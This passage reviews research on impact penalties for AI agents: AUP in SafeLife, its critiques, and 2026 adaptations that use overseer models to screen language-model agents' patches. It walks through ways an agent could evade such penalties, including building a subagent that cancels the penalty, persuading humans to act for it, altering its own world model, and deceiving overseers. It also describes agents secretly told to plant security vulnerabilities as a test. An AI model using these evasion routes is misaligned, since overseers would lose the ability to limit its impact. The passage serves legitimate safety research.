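The AUP agent earned more reward than the PPO agent on two of the four tasks, even though its training signal included a penalty. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty might work as a shaping reward, an extra signal that guides an agent towards good behaviour on its task. Designers normally need to know the task to write a shaping reward, so it would be remarkable if a penalty based on an arbitrary goal could work as one.

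On append-still-easy, the AUP agent needed about 1.4 million steps on the penalized reward to match the PPO agent, which took 2 million to level off. The reward results were mixed. The AUP agent earned less than the PPO agent on append-still. It earned more on one task in the main comparison, but in the sweep it earned 98 percent of the PPO agent's reward on that same task. The DQN agent also earned more than the PPO agent on that task, so the PPO agent had room to improve, and a gain over it may not mean much.

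The results weaken Wainwright and Eckersley's speculation that avoiding side effects must reduce performance. That may be true of a perfect agent, as Turner and colleagues note, but a trained agent is imperfect and can learn to perform better while causing fewer side effects.

### Whether the encoder does the work

A reader asked Turner whether the encoder, rather than the change in attainable utility, might be responsible for the results, and suggested testing this by setting the auxiliary discount factor to zero. Turner replied that the penalty would then vanish, because the auxiliary reward depends only on the current state, which the agent's action can't change. The reader then proposed a better test, comparing the encoder's output one step after the action with its output one step after a no-op.

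This comparison would need no auxiliary Q-network, and if it worked as well as AUP, the theory behind AUP would have little to do with its success. It might not work as well, because damage in SafeLife often takes many steps to unfold and the next screen may show little of it. The screen is also centred on the agent, so an ordinary step shifts the whole picture and could look like a large effect. The paper does not include this experiment, so it is hard to know how much of the result comes from measuring ability.

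### Missing comparisons and cost

Two reviewers of Turner and colleagues' submission asked for a comparison with reachability methods, the main alternatives to AUP in the gridworlds. The team answered that SafeLife's billions of states made the comparison unworkable, and that another group had tried to train reachability-preserving agents and found even the append-still-easy task far too hard. This is some evidence that AUP scales better, but it doesn't rule out an approximation of reachability that needs less computation, which one reviewer had asked about. The final version has no such baseline.

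The other of these two reviewers also wanted comparisons with constrained reinforcement learning, in which the agent maximizes reward while keeping a specified measure of harm below a limit. The final version omits these too, but this omission is easier to defend because those methods require someone to specify the harm in advance, and AUP is meant for cases where nobody can.

According to the meta-review of Turner and colleagues' paper, all the reviewers agreed that the results were significant and novel. The most enthusiastic reviewer, who raised the paper's score from 7 to 8 after the team's reply, still considered it a proof of concept rather than a thorough evaluation of AUP against its competitors.

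AUP took a modest 8 GPU-hours per run, compared with 6 for PPO and 16 for DQN. The random-projection variant took 7.5. The AUP figures are for one auxiliary reward, and each additional one needs its own Q-network and another million steps of training.

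## Objections, later work and reassessment, 2020 to 2026

SafeLife is much larger than a gridworld, but its conditions still favoured AUP. Agents could always choose a no-op, which some environments don't offer, and could see nearly all of a benchmark board. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had evaluated AUP in partially observable environments, where an agent may never see what it has damaged. They also described SafeLife's navigation levels, where the starting-state penalty had failed, as a harder test.

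AUP also does little to prevent damage during training, because it applies no penalty for the first 1.1 million steps and λ then starts close to zero. This does no harm in a game, but a robot learning the same way would break real objects. Turner and colleagues thought AUP was most promising for robotics tasks where an agent can train in simulation first, and they expected it to be compatible with methods for safe exploration. They warned developers not to rely blindly on any side effect penalty, however well tested. They added that competition may tempt developers to cut corners on safety where AUP lowers performance.

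### Small harms and other people's options

A reader of Turner's online summary objected that an encoder with one output would probably miss small details, some of which matter enormously. For example, killing one person in a crowded world might barely change the encoder's output. Turner replied that he didn't know enough about what the encoder had learned to say whether this would happen, though smaller changes in ability are generally harder to detect. He expected distance to be a bigger problem, because a robot's auxiliary Q-values may hardly change when it has a large effect on something a mile away. SafeLife can't settle either point, because its boards are small and no green pattern matters vastly more than another.

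Another reader pointed out that an agent can preserve its own options while destroying other people's. For example, it could protect its ability to earn money while leaving no one else able to earn any. Turner agreed, and saw this as the motivation for corrigibility, the property of letting people correct and redirect an agent. If an agent lets people use it as they wish, the options it preserves are partly theirs. But AUP's penalty doesn't make an agent corrigible in this sense. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) repeats the objection that the options AUP protects are the agent's own. SafeLife has only one agent, so the experiment could not show whether AUP protects anyone else's options.

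### The subagent argument

In 2020 Stuart Armstrong, who had co-written an early paper on low-impact AI, described how a capable agent could gain power while keeping AUP's penalty low. The Alignment Newsletter summarized his argument.

AUP never penalizes the no-op, so an agent could build a second agent, or subagent, and then stand still while the subagent works. Building a powerful helper would normally incur a penalty, because it would make the auxiliary goal easier to achieve. To avoid this, the agent designs the subagent to cancel any advantage its maker has gained if its maker ever pursues the auxiliary goal. If its maker does nothing, the subagent pursues the primary reward without restriction.

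Suppose the auxiliary Q-value of the no-op is 20, and building an obedient subagent would raise the agent's value to 35. With λ at 0.1, the penalty for building it would be 1.5 points. If the subagent instead restrains the agent so that the value stays at 20, there is no penalty.

The agent could also avoid the penalty without a subagent, by committing itself never to pursue the auxiliary goal beyond a certain point. Its measured ability would then stay low however powerful it became. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, added that it could persuade a person to act for it. They attributed the weakness to measuring impact by what the agent itself can do. A measure based on facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, would register a change whoever caused it.

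Rohin Shah, who ran the newsletter, agreed with the objection. He considered AUP's penalty a proxy for power that fails once an agent optimizes against it. Turner had instead proposed penalizing gains in the agent's ability to achieve its primary goal, because an agent can't give up that ability without hurting its performance. But in SafeLife, using the primary reward as the auxiliary reward did not reduce the damage. A penalty designed to limit power may therefore do little to prevent ordinary side effects.

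SafeLife could not test the subagent argument because its agents can't build other agents or restrict their own future choices, and they have nobody to overpower. The closest equivalent would be an agent that learned to exploit errors in the fixed auxiliary Q-network, causing damage that did not change the network's value estimates. Turner and colleagues did not report checking for this.

### Later SafeLife experiments

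Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020) took a different approach to side effects in SafeLife. In *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, they trained two agents together. A safety agent ignores the task and learns to minimize a side effect signal that SafeLife can supply at every step. A task agent learns the task, but its training also penalizes it when its action probabilities differ from the safety agent's.

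Unlike AUP, this method needs a ready-made measure of side effects to train its safety agent. AUP builds its penalty from game screens and an arbitrary goal. Miret and colleagues called the two approaches complementary because their method accepts any measure of side effects. AUP's penalty could in principle replace the measure SafeLife provides, but they did not try this.

They tested their agents on 100 levels outside the training set, a test missing from the main AUP comparison. But they also used these levels to choose the best policy from each training run, so the reported scores are probably somewhat too high.

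On still boards, Miret and colleagues' method, in which a safety agent guides the task agent, roughly matched a baseline that subtracts SafeLife's impact signal from the reward. On pruning levels with changing boards, the baseline caused few side effects but failed to solve the task, while the guided agents finished faster and earned more reward. A safety agent trained on append-still could also guide a pruning agent on changing boards without further training. Turner and colleagues ran no comparable test. Miret and colleagues didn't include AUP in their comparison, so their results don't show which of the two methods is better.

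Burden and colleagues asked whether agents become safer simply by becoming more skilled. They trained PPO and DQN agents on append-still without an impact penalty for different lengths of time, then tested each on 13,000 episodes across 13 difficulty settings. An agent passed a level by completing enough of the task to open the exit and then reaching it. Reward is reported as a share of the maximum, and side effects are reported as the normalized score.

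| Agent | Training steps | Levels passed | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 5 million | 4.3% | 0.272 | 0.229 |
| DQN | 10 million | 9.8% | 0.417 | 0.268 |
| DQN | 30 million | 29.9% | 0.495 | 0.247 |
| PPO | 5 million | 68.2% | 0.658 | 0.324 |
| PPO | 10 million | 67.8% | 0.676 | 0.241 |
| PPO | 30 million | 70.9% | 0.695 | 0.243 |
| Random actions | none | 9.7% | 0.181 | 0.688 |

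More training did not reliably make the agents safer. The DQN agent's reward nearly doubled between 5 and 30 million steps, while its side effects rose slightly. The PPO agent's side effects fell by a quarter between 5 and 10 million steps but did not fall further over the next 20 million. The safest agent was the DQN agent with the least training, which passed almost no levels.

The PPO agents caused the most side effects in episodes where they earned about 0.4 of the maximum reward. Side effects rose up to that point, then declined more slowly. Burden and colleagues suspect that in these middling episodes the agent only partly knows what to do. An agent that earns very little reward may be stuck in a loop where it disturbs nothing. They suggest using an agent's confidence to decide when it should be more cautious.

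These findings make any penalty's results harder to interpret, although they don't come from tests of AUP. A penalty that cuts a skilled agent's reward from high to middling could push the agent into the reward range where agents do the most damage. But level difficulty may explain part of the pattern, since Burden and colleagues compared episodes on boards that differed in size and number of green cells.

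### Chaos, repair and the choice of λ

In a chaotic environment, small actions have large, unpredictable consequences, so almost any action leads to a different future from the no-op. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) argued in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that this makes it hard to find a good λ. A large λ makes the agent do nothing, while a small one may let it cause serious damage because the penalty can't distinguish damage from harmless chaos.

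SafeLife is chaotic in this sense, yet AUP did best on append-spawn, the task with random growth, possibly because AUP compares Q-values instead of boards, and two very different boards can be equally good for the auxiliary goal. But Lindner and colleagues expected the problem to get worse as agents become better at predicting what their actions will do. SafeLife's auxiliary Q-network was only a rough approximation, and the output of a more accurate one might change with many harmless differences that didn't affect this one.

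Comparing each action with a no-op also gives the agent no reason to repair damage. In an example that Lindner and colleagues took from Krakovna's later work, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't remove that penalty. AUP could penalize the agent again for closing the door, because that changes its abilities. Similarly, a SafeLife agent that has started to destabilize a green pattern has no incentive to save it.

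Another difficulty is that impact can be good, bad or neutral. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the total mass of waste it produces. The system may choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste, and no value of λ fixes this. A designer using AUP could choose auxiliary rewards that reflect which effects matter, but AUP was supposed to make specifying this unnecessary.

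Designers often set λ by starting at a high value, where the agent does nothing, and lowering it until the agent does its task. Lindner and colleagues warned that a single step down could take the agent straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour. Naiff and Goel added that people might not notice when λ is too low, because the agent may foresee long-term harms that they don't.

Naiff and Goel also worried that an agent could change its own model of the world so that harmful actions appeared to have little impact. The SafeLife agent could not do this because its auxiliary Q-network was fixed, but an agent that kept updating its model would lack that protection. They suggested training models on human ratings of impact. People with opposed values often agree on which actions have a large impact, so impact may be easier to learn than human values as a whole.

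### Turner's changing view

Turner was pleased with the SafeLife results in 2020. He had expected AUP to scale, but thought it would need more engineering than it did. He was still "somewhat pessimistic about directly impact regularizing AGIs" (artificial general intelligences, or AI systems with the full range of human abilities). According to the Alignment Newsletter, he valued AUP more for clarifying the concept of impact than as a solution to AI alignment.

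In 2022 Turner began to argue against his earlier assumption that reward is an agent's goal. Reward strengthens some behaviours during training, but the trained agent may not be trying to obtain it. On this view, AUP's penalty makes habits such as walking around green patterns more likely, rather than giving the agent the goal of having little impact, and those habits may not carry over to new situations. The subagent argument also becomes less convincing as a prediction, because it assumes an agent that looks for the easiest way to obtain its penalized reward.

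Turner had expected advanced AI to come from robotics and reinforcement learning, but by October 2024 he thought it had come from language models, which learn human concepts from text. It now seemed "quaint" to him to worry that a cleaning robot would understand what its owner wanted and still break vases to save time. A robot run by a language model might still break vases if it mispredicted the effects of its actions.

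Turner concluded that his work on low-impact AI had not yet mattered for AGI. He thought AUP might one day help language-model agents recognize when to check with a person before a high-impact action, though he acknowledged that simply asking the agents to check might be enough.

### AUP's penalty in language-model agents

By 2026 researchers had adapted AUP's penalty to language-model agents. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replaced its auxiliary Q-values with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller language models. Their method leaves the agent's training unchanged and selects among the actions it proposes. It chooses the action with the highest value of

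U(s, a) − λ × Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

Here U is the agent's own score for action a in state s, qᵢ is overseer i's score, and a₀ is a cautious baseline action that replaces the no-op. The overseers don't have to agree on the best action. An action gets a large penalty if their scores for it differ greatly from their scores for the baseline.

The method also adjusts λ after every decision instead of fixing it in advance:

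new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the chosen action caused harm and 0 if it didn't, α is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and η sets the size of each adjustment. With η at 0.3 and α at 0.05, one harmful action raises λ by 0.285, and each harmless action lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel one harmful action, which matches the accepted rate of one in 20.

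Overman and Bayati proved that the long-run rate of harm is at most α, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof assumes that the baseline action is harmless, that every other action receives some penalty, and that the system observes each loss.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. For each problem, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. In about half the cases, they secretly instructed the agent to put a security vulnerability in the most thorough patch. Ten overseers based on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each patch, and the patch with the least effort served as the baseline.

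| Selection rule | Vulnerable patches | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline patch | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target α = 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target α = 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target α = 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rates of harm stayed close to their targets, but the overseers' scores added little. If a designer used the most thorough patch for a randomly chosen 9 percent of the problems and the baseline patch for the rest, about 5 percent of the chosen patches would contain a vulnerability. About 13.5 percent of the problems would be solved, compared with 14.3 percent with the overseers. The designer would need to know the 55 percent vulnerability rate in advance, whereas the new method adapts without knowing it. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from adjusting λ rather than from the AUP-style penalty.

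Overman and Bayati also compared their adaptive method with AUP at a fixed λ in a gridworld where an agent crosses cells inhabited by animals. Animals are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. In sample runs of 70 steps, the adaptive agent did less harm than the AUP agent in summer (61 against 88) but more in winter (55 against 19). It did slightly more harm in total, though it explored more of the board. The auxiliary rewards counted harm to each species directly, so the comparison didn't test whether AUP can protect something nobody specified.

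The new method avoids some of AUP's problems. It can work without a no-op. In text-based games that had none, Overman and Bayati used the action with the fewest ethical violations as the baseline. The subagent trick would not work in its original form because overseers score actions directly instead of measuring the agent's own abilities, though an agent might still deceive the overseers. But the method can adjust λ only if someone can recognize harm after it happens, whereas AUP was designed for harms nobody had thought to specify. Overman and Bayati also cautioned that controlling an average rate of harm is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

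Directly penalizing a known harm can also help language-model agents, though this differs from AUP, which uses auxiliary goals and a comparison with a no-op. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, studied agents that sometimes broke an absent team's software while helping each other. A penalty for that damage cut the share of harmful favours from 43.9 to 24.1 percent, but it also cut the share of tasks on which agents helped each other from 77.5 to 70.5 percent. Telling agents which of their edits had caused failures worked better, cutting harmful favours to 20.7 percent and raising help to 87.0 percent.
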